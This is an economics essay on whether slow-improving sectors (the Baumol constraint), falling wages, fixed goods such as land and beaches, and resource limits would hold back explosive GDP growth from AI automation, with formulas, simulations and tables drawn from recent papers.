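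The model explains why growth stays constant, but not why it would be slow. The 400% growth rate depends entirely on how long a good takes to become free after people first buy it. If this took 100 years instead of one, GDP would grow 4% a year, and if AI then cut it to ten years, growth would rise to 40%. New goods would keep measured growth near today's rate only if AI barely changed how long this takes, or moved spending toward goods that improve more slowly.

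Trammell makes a related argument that growth could be fast: robots that did everything people do at 100 times the speed could fit the next thousand years of economic history into ten. Progress might be slower than that if some inventions have to wait for others. Robots might also change the course of that history, for example by inventing new goods much faster than they improved old ones. People could then become better off while GDP grew more slowly.

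### Steady growth from a steady flow of new goods

*Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (Horii, 2025) develops a similar idea to explain ordinary growth. American output per person has grown at a nearly constant rate for almost two centuries. Most theories explain this by making the quantity, quality or variety of goods grow exponentially, which requires each generation of ideas to help the next by exactly the right amount. Horii shows that measured GDP can grow at a constant rate even if none of these grows exponentially. This requires new goods to keep arriving, each good to become cheaper relative to newer ones as it ages, and people to spend little on very old goods.

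In Horii's simplest example, researchers invent one new medicine in each period, for a disease nobody could treat before. It costs 2 at first, 1 in the next period and nothing after that. People use one unit, then two, then three. At current prices, this period's output is worth 4: one unit of the newest medicine at 2, plus two units of the previous one at 1. The previous period's output is worth only 1 at the same prices, because its newest medicine now costs 1 and the others are free. Measured growth therefore stays at 300% per period, even though the only real change each time is one more treatable disease. If a period lasted 40 years, this would be about 3.5% a year.

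The full model gives a formula for long-run growth:

g = β(ψ − ε)/(1 − ε)

Here β is how fast a brand-new good improves, ε is the price elasticity of demand for each good, and ψ, a number up to 1, measures how well improvement keeps up as the good ages. With Horii's illustrative values of 4% for β, 0.9 for ψ and 0.8 for ε, GDP grows 2% a year. If ε is as high as ψ, growth falls to zero.

In this formula, growth is faster when people respond less to low prices. With ε at 0.5, growth would be 3.2%. This is the reverse of Baumol's result, although in both models spending moves to whatever is still expensive. In Horii's model, the newest goods are the expensive ones, and they improve fastest, so growth continues. Whether new goods relieve or renew the Baumol constraint therefore depends mainly on whether they improve faster than existing goods.

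In this model, inventing more goods each year raises GDP growth only temporarily. If research becomes 10% more productive, 10% more new goods eventually arrive each year, but there are also 10% more existing goods by then, so growth returns to its old rate. To raise growth permanently, AI would have to make each good improve faster after its launch. With Horii's other parameter values unchanged, explosive growth of 30% a year would require new goods to improve 60% a year at first, instead of 4%.

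Old goods can also lose their share because new ones replace them, as smartphones replaced pocket calculators. Horii finds that growth can then continue even when people respond strongly to low prices, and that faster obsolescence raises the growth rate. This applies even if the new goods are no better. Advertising that makes people tire of last year's clothes can raise measured GDP growth by moving spending to products whose prices are still falling quickly. In the extreme case, GDP keeps growing while people become no more satisfied.

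### What the new capability is for

Coyle argues that economists have concentrated on how much AI will raise productivity and have rarely asked what people will use the extra productivity for. In its economic scenarios, for example, Anthropic derives growth rates of 2.4%, 5.4% and 15.4% a year from AI's effects on jobs. For Coyle, growth comes from meeting human needs, so it depends on problems people still want to solve. A problem that has already been solved adds little to further growth. An hour of good reading light took three hours of work to pay for in the mid-nineteenth century and under half a second in the late twentieth, so making light even cheaper would now hardly affect growth.

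If AI makes much cognitive work cheap, Coyle expects its share of the economy to fall, as happened with electricity and printing. AI's effect on growth would then depend on how much people value the discoveries it makes possible in areas such as health, materials and energy. A cure for a common disease could create a large new market, but one more image generator among thousands would not.

Coyle's examples are good evidence that a technology can transform an economy and still end up with a small share of it. They are weaker evidence of how fast growth could be along the way. Electricity took decades to spread, and people had to think of each new use for it. AI could look for unmet needs itself and design products to meet them, which might bring new goods to market much sooner.

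Coyle also predicts that value will shift toward human relationships, trust and handmade things. If so, spending will move to goods that machines can't make more plentiful, which is the opposite of what the hopeful case requires. The prediction agrees with Imas's argument about the relational sector, but Coyle doesn't estimate how much people would spend this way.

### What slow growth would mean for living standards

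GDP could grow slowly even while technology advanced and people became better off, because GDP growth depends mostly on how quickly the things people spend most of their money on become plentiful. In the two-good example, GDP grows only 1.5% a year after year 14, but people have 66 units of good 2, which didn't exist before automation. Without good 2, GDP would grow 100% a year, but good 1 alone would take more than 60 years to make people as satisfied as they already are with both.

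GDP is a good guide to which countries are richer today, because they can all buy roughly the same goods, but a much poorer guide to which of two possible futures would be better, since those might contain different goods. Trammell illustrates this with a list of goods in which the first grows 5% a year, the second half as fast, the third a third as fast, and so on. A society that invents only the first good grows 5% a year in the long run, while one that invents the first five grows 1% a year but is better off.

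The banker Nathan Rothschild, the richest person in the world in the 1830s, died of an infection that about $10 of antibiotics could probably cure today. No amount of money could have bought antibiotics in 1836. Trammell and Jones use this example in a paper that Pethokoukis quotes in *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI*. In Horii's model, eventually no income, however large, can make someone limited to the original goods as well off as an ordinary person with the new ones. At the illustrative values above, this happens within 200 years.

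Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, try to measure such gains from how much people will pay to stay alive. If workers accept one extra death per 10,000 of them in return for $1,000 more a year each, they are valuing a life at $10 million. When this value rises faster than can be explained by money mattering less to richer people, life itself has presumably become better. The formula is

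growth in lifetime wellbeing = growth in the value of a life + ρ − i

where ρ is how much people prefer the present to the future and i is the interest rate. For the United States from 1940 to 2024, Trammell and Jones put these at 6%, 1% and 4.7% a year, so wellbeing rose 2.3% a year, or nearly sevenfold. A second way of estimating the value of a life gives about fivefold. The usual method, which looks only at consumption, finds roughly a doubling.

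These estimates are fragile. Using an interest rate 4 percentage points above the rate on short-term government debt implies that wellbeing fell by more than half. Even the main estimate has wellbeing falling 0.5% a year since 1980, despite the internet and much better cancer treatment. People may also value their lives more for other reasons, such as a loss of belief in heaven. The method is a reasonable way to look for benefits that GDP leaves out, but we can't yet use it to measure their size.

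GDP growth can also overstate gains in welfare. Baqaee and Burstein find in *Welfare and Output with Income Effects and Taste Shocks* that if spending moved to slow sectors because people became richer or their tastes changed, and not because of prices, Baumol's cost disease has done twice as much harm to welfare as GDP suggests. Chain-weighted GDP gives slow services a small weight in the early years, when people spent little on them. If we judge the whole period by what people want now, those services get a large weight from the start, so their slow progress reduces measured welfare growth more.

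An average also may not show who benefits. If the important new good were a treatment for ageing that only a few people could afford, slow growth in its supply would hurt everyone waiting for it, however cheap everything else became. Slow GDP growth would then reflect a real shortage of what people most wanted.

Some people use GDP growth forecasts to judge how soon AI could upset the balance of power between countries or become dangerous. Trammell warns that GDP growth is much less closely tied to these outcomes than it seems, and suggests tracking energy use instead to measure the physical scale of the economy. GDP growth may still be a fair measure of how fast the world seems to be changing, if people pay most attention to what they spend most on.

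## What falling wages would do to the price of human services

In Baumol's argument, human services get more expensive because sectors with slow productivity growth have to match the rising pay in sectors with fast growth, or they lose their workers. If AI stopped pay from rising, an hour of nursing or violin teaching would stop getting more expensive, even if nurses and teachers never worked any faster.

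If people supply a fixed number of hours, the share of spending that goes to them shrinks whenever their wages grow more slowly than the economy, so the Baumol constraint can ease even if wages do not fall.

### Why air-conditioner repair costs so much

Danco (2025), in *Why AC is cheap, but AC repair is a luxury*, gives an example of the link. The AI boom has created demand for technicians to install cooling systems in data centres. If that work pays $150 an hour, a technician won't repair a home air conditioner for less, even though home repair has nothing to do with AI. Some apprentices who would have become plumbers also choose cooling work, so plumbing gets more expensive too. Households can pay these prices because the boom has made society richer.

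The example assumes that AI creates well-paid jobs that technicians can take. If AI instead displaced millions of office workers and created few good jobs, many of those workers would turn to repair, care, cleaning and dog walking, and the extra competition would push down the hourly price of these services.

Displaced workers crowding into human services could make those services much cheaper, but only for a while. Suppose the elasticity of substitution (σ) between human services and everything else is 0.5, and displaced workers double the hours on offer. The price of an hour relative to other goods then falls to a quarter of its old level. If machines then raise the output of everything else by 20% a year, the relative price rises 44% a year and returns to its old level in less than four years. A second doubling of hours would delay that return by about four more years, but eventually there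 would be no workers left to move.

Human services would stay cheap only if displaced workers also needed the money. In a post on how full automation would affect wages, Trammell expects most people's income to come eventually from investments or redistribution. Someone with a large income from shares may not want to clean houses for $15 an hour, so fewer people would offer such services and the price would rise again.

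The link between wages in different jobs could also weaken because workers can't move between them. Danco suggests that the parts of jobs left to people may become so specialised that one worker can no longer replace another. High pay in data centres would then have no effect on dog walkers' pay.

### Pay tied to the value of compute

For human services to stay cheap, something has to limit their price after the last displaced worker has moved. In Restrepo's model, the limit is the compute it would take to do the same work. Once machines can do every bottleneck task, the long-run wage of a person with skill s is

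W(s) = A × CEU(s)

where A is again the output from one unit of compute and CEU(s) the compute needed to replace that person. In other words, people earn the value of the compute they save.

Some people do supplementary work that machines could do but don't. The large supply of people for such work keeps their pay below this ceiling and makes it wasteful to use compute instead, so they stay employed.

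Suppose a machine needs 200 units of compute to replace an hour of a tutor's work, and each unit costs 25 cents. A tutor can't charge more than $50 an hour, because families would switch to the machine. If neither number changes, that limit stays at $50 however rich the families become. If better software cuts the compute needed to 80 units, the limit falls to $20. If the price of compute also drops to 10 cents a unit, the limit falls to $8.

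In Restrepo's model, both numbers become constant in the long run. The path there depends on what delays automation. If a shortage of compute delays it, pay changes smoothly, with periods of decline as machines take over some of a worker's tasks. If a lack of suitable software delays it, pay for a skill can stay high for years and then drop suddenly when machines can do the last task that requires it. Human services could therefore become much more expensive before they become cheap.

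A ceiling on pay weakens the Baumol constraint even if people never work more hours or get any faster. Suppose human services start with 30% of spending, people always supply the same number of hours, and the output of everything else grows 20% a year. Total growth starts at 14% a year. It then depends on how fast the price of an hour rises relative to other goods:

| Price of an hour of human service | Human share of spending after 10 years | After 20 years | Total growth after 10 years | After 20 years |
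|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 6% | 1% | 18.7% | 19.8% |
| Rises 20% a year | 30% | 30% | 14% | 14% |
| Rises 44% a year (σ of 0.5) | 73% | 94% | 5.5% | 1.1% |

If pay stays constant, human services hardly affect growth after 20 years, even though people provide as much of them as before. In the last row, where buyers have no good alternative to a human, growth almost stops.

Wages would keep rising in Restrepo's model if machines also did scientific research, because better technology makes both compute and people more productive. In the earlier example, where compute grows 20% a year and output about 27%, wages would grow about 7% a year. The share of income going to a fixed number of workers would still halve roughly every four years.

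Labour's share of income therefore falls toward zero whether or not pay keeps rising. Restrepo sets an upper limit on that share by comparing the computing power of all human brains with that of brains and machines combined. On the lowest estimate cited, 10¹⁵ operations per second per brain, 3.5 billion workers have about 3,500 times the capacity of today's computers. If computing capacity grew at its 1980 to 2007 rate, machines would take about 32 years to catch up, so this limit would not force labour's share down much for decades.

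Average wages can still end up higher than before. Restrepo imagines moving 1% of workers to a zone without AI, where they would go back to the old methods and produce as much as they used to earn. In an efficient market, nobody can raise total output by moving workers around, so these workers must already earn at least that much outside the zone.

That proof starts from an economy with no compute, which makes it a weak guarantee for workers today. Thompson and colleagues point out that workers might not benefit from a move from partial to full automation, since wages have tended to fall when machines took over workers' most expert tasks. Owners of AI might also gain enough political power to pay people less than their work is worth. The proof also fails if the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for land or energy, although Restrepo thinks AI would help expand the supply of both.

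### Why full automation could raise or lower wages

The average wage equals output per worker multiplied by labour's share of income. If output per worker rises tenfold while labour's share falls from 60% to 6%, the average wage stays the same. According to Trammell, almost any economic model implies that full automation would greatly raise output and greatly reduce labour's share, but theory alone can't establish which effect is larger.

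If machines are perfect substitutes for people, output can take the form

Y = AK + BL

where K is the number of machines, L is the number of workers, and A and B are what each machine and each worker adds. The wage is B, so building more machines neither raises nor lowers it. Trammell compares the arrival of robots to population growth. If the number of people doubles and so does the equipment they use, each person produces as much as before.

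The level of B depends partly on how much capital it takes to build a robot. In one of Trammell's examples, robots and people use the same kinds of equipment, and a third of income goes to equipment. If robots take eight times as much capital to build, human wages are twice as high, because more of the economy's capital is left for tools that make people productive.

Pay can also rise quickly if machines are good but imperfect substitutes. Trammell illustrates this with

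Y = (√(AK) + √(BL))²

which corresponds to a σ of 2. Let B and L both equal 1. If machines contribute 100 units (AK = 100), output is 121, the wage is 11 and labour's share is 9%. If they contribute 10,000 units, output is 10,201, the wage is 101 and labour's share is 1%. Workers earn nine times as much, yet their work has almost stopped affecting growth.

Wages fall only if something else in the economy gets worse for workers. Robots might take up natural resources, leaving less for each person to work with, or capital might move away from the tools people use. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy with one sector run entirely by robots and another in which people work with equipment. When robots become more productive, investors move money out of that equipment and into robots. If equipment receives a third of the income in the human sector, a fourfold improvement in robots cuts wages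 in half unless the human sector improves too. A carer, for example, might have an older van and no lifting hoist because investors could earn more from an automated factory.

In Korinek and Suh's model in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), wages depend on a race between automation and investment. Investment raises pay by making the remaining human tasks more valuable, but if automation outpaces it so much that some workers go back to tasks machines can also do, everyone's pay falls to the return on an equivalent machine. This can happen well before full automation. In an example with ten times as much capital as labour, pay drops about 85% as the automated share of tasks rises from 83% to 91%.

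They simulate four scenarios:

- If machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, output grows about 2% a year and wages rise with it.
- If full automation arrives after 20 years, wages grow slightly at first and then collapse before it is complete.
- If it arrives after five years, wages collapse after about three.
- If machines quickly take over many tasks but a long tail of hard ones remains, wages collapse and then start to recover around year nine, once investment has caught up.

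The last scenario suggests that cheap human services could be temporary even if the original displacement is permanent.

Korinek and Suh's formulas also give long-run growth rates. With their parameter values, including a σ of 0.5 between tasks, the results are:

| Share of remaining human tasks automated each year | Growth of pay | Growth of output |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2% |
| 5% | 10% | 10% |
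| 9% | 18% | 18% |
| 12% | 12% | 18% |
| 15% | 6% | 18% |
| 20% | None, after a collapse | 18% |

When the pace of automation is at most 9% a year, pay and output grow together, and that slow pace limits both. Jones and Tonetti estimate the historical pace at about 1.7%, well within this range. Above 9%, human tasks no longer limit growth, but pay still rises as long as automation stays below 18% a year. Growth can therefore escape the Baumol constraint without a collapse in wages, though a collapse is possible.

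The estimated size of the collapse is not very reliable. Trammell calls the calculation of where wages would settle misguided because it holds one parameter fixed as machines become perfect substitutes for people. There is no particular reason to fix that parameter, and fixing a different one could give almost any wage.

The historical evidence is also weak. Labour's share of American income fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) estimates that the falling share contributed about 16% of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019, because it came with higher output. But its formula uses the logarithm of capital per hour of work, so a lower labour share raises wages if capital is measured in dollars and lowers them if it is measured in thousands of dollars. Wages can rise while labour's share falls, but a decline of this size is a poor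 guide to a decline toward zero.

### Cheap human work can't be the bottleneck

Falling wages would make human services cheap, but wages may not stay low if those services are what limits growth. Suppose the owners of AI become very rich and want more human care, teaching or live music, for which they accept no substitute. They will outbid one another for the limited hours available, so pay will rise and the Baumol constraint will return. If pay instead stays low while output keeps growing, human work is not limiting growth, because buyers either have enough of it already or are willing to use something else.

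The result depends on what buyers will accept and on who can supply the work:

| Assumption about human work | Pay | Share of spending | Baumol constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can replace it with a fixed amount of compute | Reaches a ceiling | Falls toward zero | Disappears |
| Machines are good but imperfect substitutes (σ above 1) | Rises more slowly than output | Falls toward zero | Disappears |
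| Capital moves from workers' tools to robots that can produce everything | Falls | Falls toward zero | Disappears |
| Buyers insist on people (σ below 1), and displaced workers crowd in | Falls, then rises faster than output | Falls, then rises toward 100% | Eases, then returns |
| Buyers insist on people (σ below 1), and few can do the work | Rises faster than output | Rises toward 100% | Strengthens |

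In the first three rows, machines have already removed the bottleneck, and wages grow slowly as a result. Lower wages relieve the bottleneck by themselves only in the fourth row, and only temporarily. The falling-wage reply therefore mostly amounts to the claim that machines can replace human work, and the price of that work is a useful sign of whether they have.

A service can lose its importance for growth without disappearing. Trammell and Korinek note that horses and sailing boats once did a much larger share of the world's work. Since motors replaced them, total spending on both has risen and fallen with technology and fashion but has not approached zero.

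A test of whether human work still limits growth should compare output with the pay of the people who are hardest to replace. The pay of a single occupation is not enough, because translators' wages could collapse while electricians' wages soared, and growth would then depend on electricians.

### Hands-on and licensed jobs

Hands-on services may become more expensive over the next few years even if AI displaces many office workers. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) modelled this for Anthropic's research institute in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. Their model divides American workers into cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and office work, and all others, such as construction. In the model, AI automates only cognitive tasks.

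In the most extreme scenario, output in 2030 is 32% higher than it would have been without AI. Pay is 11.5% lower in cognitive occupations and 34% higher in all others. Those other occupations also employ more people, so their share of spending rises, as Baumol's theory predicts. An hour of air-conditioner repair would cost a third more, while an hour with an accountant would get cheaper.

Hands-on pay rises because workers switch occupations slowly. Nearly 18% of cognitive workers are unemployed in this scenario, so many displaced workers have not yet moved into other jobs. If cognitive pay could adjust freely, it would fall by more than 42%, and unemployment among cognitive workers would be 2.6%. In the model's long run, everyone earns the same wage, so the large gap between the two groups is temporary.

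Average pay also depends on how quickly investors supply more capital. In the extreme scenario, it ends up 9% lower than without AI if they respond very slowly, and 30% higher if their response is unlimited. The model leaves out advances in robots, which could limit what a repair technician charges. Korinek and colleagues say AI's effects on the labour market have been relatively muted so far, so the figures for hands-on pay remain a forecast.

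Laws can keep pay high for longer. Danco expects governments to protect jobs by requiring a person to perform or approve certain safety functions. If AI does 99% of such a job, the remaining 1% can become very valuable, because the job can't be completed without it. Danco quotes Dwarkesh Patel speculating that this might already be raising radiologists' pay. A safety driver in a robotaxi has less bargaining power, because many other people could do the job. In either job, pay could fall abruptly once the law no longer required a person.

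Suppose a radiologist earns $300 an hour and must spend two minutes approving each scan that an AI has read. Approval then adds $10 to the price of a scan. If cheap AI makes scans ten times as common, hospitals need ten times as many hours of approval. Radiologists' pay will rise unless more doctors can qualify or the law allows shorter checks. Because the law requires a licence for this job, displaced workers without one can't move into it and ease the shortage.

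Korinek and Suh estimate how much output the economy could lose if such protection covered enough of it to keep wages growing as fast as possible. In their scenario where full automation would arrive after 20 years, the government starts slowing automation after 14. Wages then keep growing instead of collapsing. The loss is small at first but eventually reaches almost all the output the economy could have produced.

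## What stays scarce when all labour can be automated

Even if robots could do every job, some things would stay scarce, such as coastline, original paintings and first place in a contest. Trammell lists several things that might permanently hold back GDP, including natural resources needed for production, natural resources that people enjoy directly (such as beaches), historical artifacts, fast routes (such as restricted road lanes and cleared flight paths for private jets), some aspects of government, and the human touch. Trammell gives a one-in-three chance that something like this stops growth from rising more than tenfold, roughly the threshold for explosive growth. With other reasons for slow growth included, Trammell puts the chance of staying below that threshold at about a half. These odds are a personal judgement, but they come from someone who expects full automation.

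Of the items on the list, a shortage of copper or energy would limit how much an economy could make. A shortage of beaches wouldn't limit what robots could make, but it would lower measured growth if people spent most of their money on beaches.

### How large the fixed share would have to be

If goods in fixed supply take a share s of spending and everything else grows at the rate g, real GDP grows at

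(1 − s)g

Fixed goods add nothing to growth, however expensive they become, because their quantity never changes. If output of all other goods grows at g = 30% a year, total growth is 27% when fixed goods take 10% of spending and 15% when they take 50%. Growth would fall to 3%, about the recent world average, only if fixed goods took 90% of spending.

As with slow goods, their share rises only if the elasticity of substitution (σ) between them and everything else is below 1. The ratio of spending on fixed goods to spending on everything else then grows in proportion to Q^((1−σ)/σ), where Q is the quantity of everything else. The table assumes that Q grows 30% a year:

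| σ | Years until fixed goods take 90%, starting from 10% | Starting from 1% | Most that real GDP can ever rise, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7 | 11 | 2.7 times |
| 0.5 | 17 | 26 | 10 times |
| 0.7 | 39 | 60 | 215 times |
| 0.9 | 151 | 233 | A billion times |

The last column applies Jones and Tonetti's weak-link formula, treating the fixed goods as the weak link. With σ at 0.7, growth would stay above 15% a year for about two decades before the fixed goods made up half of spending.

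Cheap machine-made goods can make land either more or less expensive. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) models an economy with an automated good, a fixed good such as land, and a basic resource that people can either consume or turn into the automated good. If people care equally about land and the basic resource, the total rent on land equals the amount of the resource left over after making the automated good. For example, if 40 of 100 units go into automated goods, the rent is 60. The rent rises to 90 if automation lets people satisfy their wants with only 10 units, but falls to 40 if they respond to lower prices by using 60. In the simplest version of the model, rents rise only if doubling the automated good cuts the value of one more unit by more than half.

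### What people spend on land today

About 9% of American household spending appears to go to residential land. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Expenditures* (2026) reports that households spent an average of $27,790 on housing in 2025, or 33.9% of their total spending, but that includes electricity, furniture and cleaning supplies, which robots could make more plentiful. Households spent $17,626 on shelter alone, or 21.5% of the total, and much of that paid for buildings, which robots could also produce. *Land Price Appreciation During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024), from the US housing finance regulator FHFA, estimates that land made up 39.9% of the value of single-family homes in 2022, up from 37.0% in 2012. Multiplying that share by shelter's 21.5% gives the 9% figure, which is rough because it applies the land share of single-family homes to flats as well and leaves out the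 land under shops and offices.

Land's share is therefore near the 10% starting point in the table, and it may be rising. Spending on shelter grew 8.0% in 2025, while all spending grew 4.3%, and residential land prices rose about 8% a year between 2012 and 2022. But much of the residential land value is in a few places. The 40 or so counties with the most homes, many of them in California, have more of it than the other thousand counties in the annual data combined. In the typical county, land is only about 18% of a home's value.

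The shortage is mostly of desirable locations, so it could ease if people no longer had to live near their jobs, though they might then compete for scenic places instead. FHFA found that the three counties where land prices rose most after 2019 all had many natural attractions.

Other fixed goods make up a much smaller share of the economy. Trammell's Forethought essay puts mining at 1.2% of American GDP, and all arts, entertainment and recreation at 1.1%. These small shares are somewhat reassuring, but they are a poor guide to a much richer economy, because the share of fixed goods would rise as everything else became abundant.

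An example shows how suddenly this could happen. Trammell uses the formula for human services, but it works equally well for beaches. Suppose a person's satisfaction is

10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−B))

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and B is the quantity of beach visits, fixed at 1. Machine-made goods can provide up to ten times as much satisfaction as beaches, and people can live well without beaches. If K starts at 1 and grows 30% a year, the shares change as follows:

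| Machine-made goods (K) | Years from the start | Beaches' share of spending | Real GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 9% | 27% |
| 2 | 2.6 | 12% | 26% |
| 4 | 5.3 | 33% | 20% |
| 8 | 7.9 | 93% | 2% |

Beaches come to dominate spending because people have almost all the machine-made goods they want. Beaches' share of spending rises by only three percentage points during the first doubling, so an economist who studied only that doubling would have little reason to expect them to dominate later. The example leaves out new goods, which could give people more reasons to spend on what machines make.

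### Energy, minerals and sites

*The AI industrial explosion part 1* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast a fully automated economy could reproduce its own factories. The calculation uses American data on what 398 industries buy from one another, and assumes no new technology except the automation. If the economy reinvested everything, it could double in 9 to 14 months, even with poorer ores, a switch to renewable power and construction delays. With more realistic saving, doubling would take one to two years.

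Copper is a good test of whether minerals would run short. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the stock of buildings and machines would require mining about as much again. Copper ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today. In an economy ten times larger, it would contain about 0.15%. Below about 0.1%, copper no longer forms separate grains, so extracting it means breaking down the rock chemically, which takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

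Before that point, aluminium could replace copper in most electrical uses. Aluminium makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust, and an aluminium cable carries the same current at half the weight, though it has to be thicker. Binder estimates that poorer metal ores would lower the maximum growth rate by only about 2 percentage points.

Fossil fuels are a tighter limit. Building an economy four times today's size would use up most of the remaining oil, and burning enough coal to replace it would be disastrous for the climate. In *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, Binder finds that running the economy on today's solar panels would cut its maximum growth rate by more than half, because the solar industry takes about 1.6 years to produce enough to replace its own equipment. Lighter, short-lived panels could shorten this to weeks, but nobody has built them at scale.

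The world now uses about 18 terawatts of power, and solar panels covering all land could supply about 6,000. If energy use grew in step with output, an economy growing 30% a year would reach that limit in 22 years. Known reserves of iodine and caesium, which Binder's panel design needs, would run out once the panels supplied about 100 terawatts, in less than seven years. Seawater contains more iodine, and other designs might avoid caesium. Land would also become a constraint well before year 22, because the panels would compete with farms, homes and beaches. Physical resources therefore seem to allow a decade or two of explosive growth, but not much more without better efficiency or energy from beyond the land surface.

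*The industrial explosion* takes a more optimistic view of history, claiming that resource shortages have never capped GDP growth because people used resources more efficiently, found substitutes and improved their mines. A reader objected that people spent most of history at the limit of what their land could feed. That is true of farming societies, but the paper's claim fits the last two centuries, when economies moved from animal power to coal, oil, gas and sunlight. At 30% growth, the next substitutes would have to arrive about ten times faster.

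An input can also lose its value even when its supply is fixed. In one of Song's simulations, a fixed stock of compute becomes so productive that it easily meets demand, and its owners' income falls from 64 to almost nothing. In another, compute strictly limits output while people want more of it, and the owners' income rises from 446 to 607. Factory land would resemble the first case if each hectare could produce ever more, and the second if a zoning law capped output per hectare.

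Political decisions can limit physical output too. If every new power line needs a vote in parliament, the number of votes limits the number of power lines, however many robots could build them. Trammell expects rules such as occupational licensing to slow growth only for a while, because some country would eventually let machines do the work. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, an interview with Binder, also covers why competition makes restraint unstable. For example, suppose two economies of equal size could each double every ten months by reinvesting everything. If one does so and the other reinvests only half, the first would produce more than twice as much as the second after two years. Restraint would be easier to sustain if the largest countries agreed to it together.

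### Beaches, paintings and rank

Suppose that beaches, artifacts and similar goods take 90% of spending and GDP growth falls to 3%, while robots still make 30% more of everything else each year. Trammell points out that a government could make GDP growth explode again by banning people from renting beaches and artifacts. Measured GDP would drop when the ban began, then grow 30% a year, because it would include only the fast-growing goods. People would have no more of the fast-growing goods than they would without the ban, and they could no longer buy what they valued most. A ban on trading copper would not have this effect, because factories need copper to keep producing.

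Substitutes could keep these goods from taking so large a share of spending. If a painting kept a constant share of spending while the economy grew a millionfold, its price would rise a millionfold relative to other goods. At that price, it would be worth spending a great deal to invent something the buyer liked just as much. Trammell's Forethought essay cites original Coca-Cola, which only one company can make. Its share of American soda sales fell from over 50% in 1940 to under 20% today, as competitors introduced other drinks.

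Many scarce pleasures also take time. A beach visit takes an afternoon, and people might not go even to a free beach if machines offered much better ways to spend that time. Trammell makes this argument about human performances. It is less convincing for a sea view from the living room, which takes no time away from anything else.

Only one person can come first, but people mostly spend money on ways of competing for rank, and machines can multiply many of these. Trammell calls them "contest goods" and gives examples such as weapons, legal services, marketing and beauty products. If doubling everyone's weapons halves the value of one more weapon, weapons' share of spending stays constant while their quantity grows. An arms race that took half of all spending and grew 30% a year would add 15 percentage points to GDP growth without making anyone safer. Rich people competing to own the most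 rockets would also add to growth. Competition for rank restores the Baumol constraint only when people bid for fixed things, such as a house on a particular street.

GDP also includes investment, which limits the share that scarce consumption goods can take up. If an economy invests 20% of its output, these goods can make up at most 80% of GDP, so GDP would grow at least 6% a year when everything else grows 30%. If it invests half, GDP would grow at least 15% a year. This requires people to keep building machines even when they want little more of what the machines make. One reason they might, according to Binder, is that companies and countries that invest less would soon fall behind their rivals.

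## How long the slow sectors would delay faster growth

If machines eventually do every essential task, the Baumol constraint only postpones explosive growth. The delay could be five years or a century, and published models support both. When Jones and Tonetti project past automation trends forward, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In GATE, a model from the research group Epoch AI, the world economy grows more than 20% a year almost at once. Both models treat tasks as complements, so slow tasks hold back growth, but they differ mainly in how quickly machines take over those tasks.

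### If past trends continue

Jones and Tonetti start their simulations in 2020. In the slower of two scenarios, machines' productivity grows 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's, which is the average gap for American private business since 1950. Growth speeds up, but by 2060 income per person is only 13% higher than it would have been with steady 2% growth, a gain equal to about six years of growth at that rate.

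If automation keeps its historical pace, whether machines can ever do every task makes almost no difference over this period. Jones and Tonetti ran the scenario with full automation, with people keeping 3% of tasks forever, and with a human share that shrinks toward zero. The three paths look the same for 75 years because they differ only in the hardest tasks, which machines don't reach until much later.

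In the faster scenario, the productivity of machines grows 9.5 percentage points a year faster than that of people throughout the economy, as it has in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% in 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some of the essential work.

These numbers have moved between versions. The January draft had only the slower scenario, and the slides from Jones's talk in May have later results than the March paper:

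| Version (2026) | Past trends: income above trend in 2060 | Computers' pace: growth in 2040 | Computers' pace: income in 2050, compared with trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 19% | – | – |
| March | 13% | 9.6% | 7.4 times |
| May | 15% | 13.0% | 23.5 times |

In all three versions, continuing past trends would bring little change by 2060. The faster scenario is much more sensitive to revisions, which tripled its figure for income in 2050 within a month.

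Its dates are also probably too early. The faster scenario puts economic growth at 4.2% a year in 2020, but American growth has made no such lasting jump. If machines instead began improving at the computer industry's pace in 2027, growth would reach 10% in the late 2040s, and the explosion would come in the 2060s.

### A loop that takes decades to go round

Growth speeds up in these simulations because automation helps pay for more automation. The economy spends a constant share of its output on research, so 1% more output funds 1% more research. Ideas get harder to find as they accumulate, so with the values Jones and Tonetti use, 1% more research eventually adds only a third of 1% to the stock of ideas.

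In the slower scenario, each 1% added to the stock of ideas makes machines 4.1% better and people 0.5% better. Better machines take over more tasks, and higher output allows people to build more machines. In one round, the original 1% rise in output produces a further rise of 0.95%. The ratio between the two, 0.95, is the Φ from the earlier discussion of long-run growth. Each later round adds 0.95 times as much as the one before, so together these further rises add up to 19 times the original. In the faster scenario, 1% more ideas makes machines 10% better, and each round is about twice as large as the one before.

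The loop is powerful but slow. At the start of the simulation, the stock of ideas grows about 1% a year. If research spending rises permanently, the stock closes the gap to its new path at three times that growth rate, or about 3% a year, so half the effect takes about 23 years to arrive. This is why growth takes 40 years to explode even in the faster scenario, where Φ is about 2.

Φ depends on both σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, and the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. The table uses the rough version of the formula, which gives 0.98 where the full calculation gives 0.95:

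| σ | 1% of remaining tasks automated a year | 1.7% (past average) | 4% (computer industry) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.83 |
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 2.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.30 | 2.83 |
| 0.6 | 1.00 | 1.58 | 3.50 |

Growth eventually explodes if this number is above 1. At the past pace of automation, it is above 1 with a σ of 0.5 but not with a σ of 0.3, and both values of σ are within the usual range of estimates. So even if we assume that automation continues at its past pace, we can't tell whether the Baumol constraint would only delay explosive growth or prevent it.

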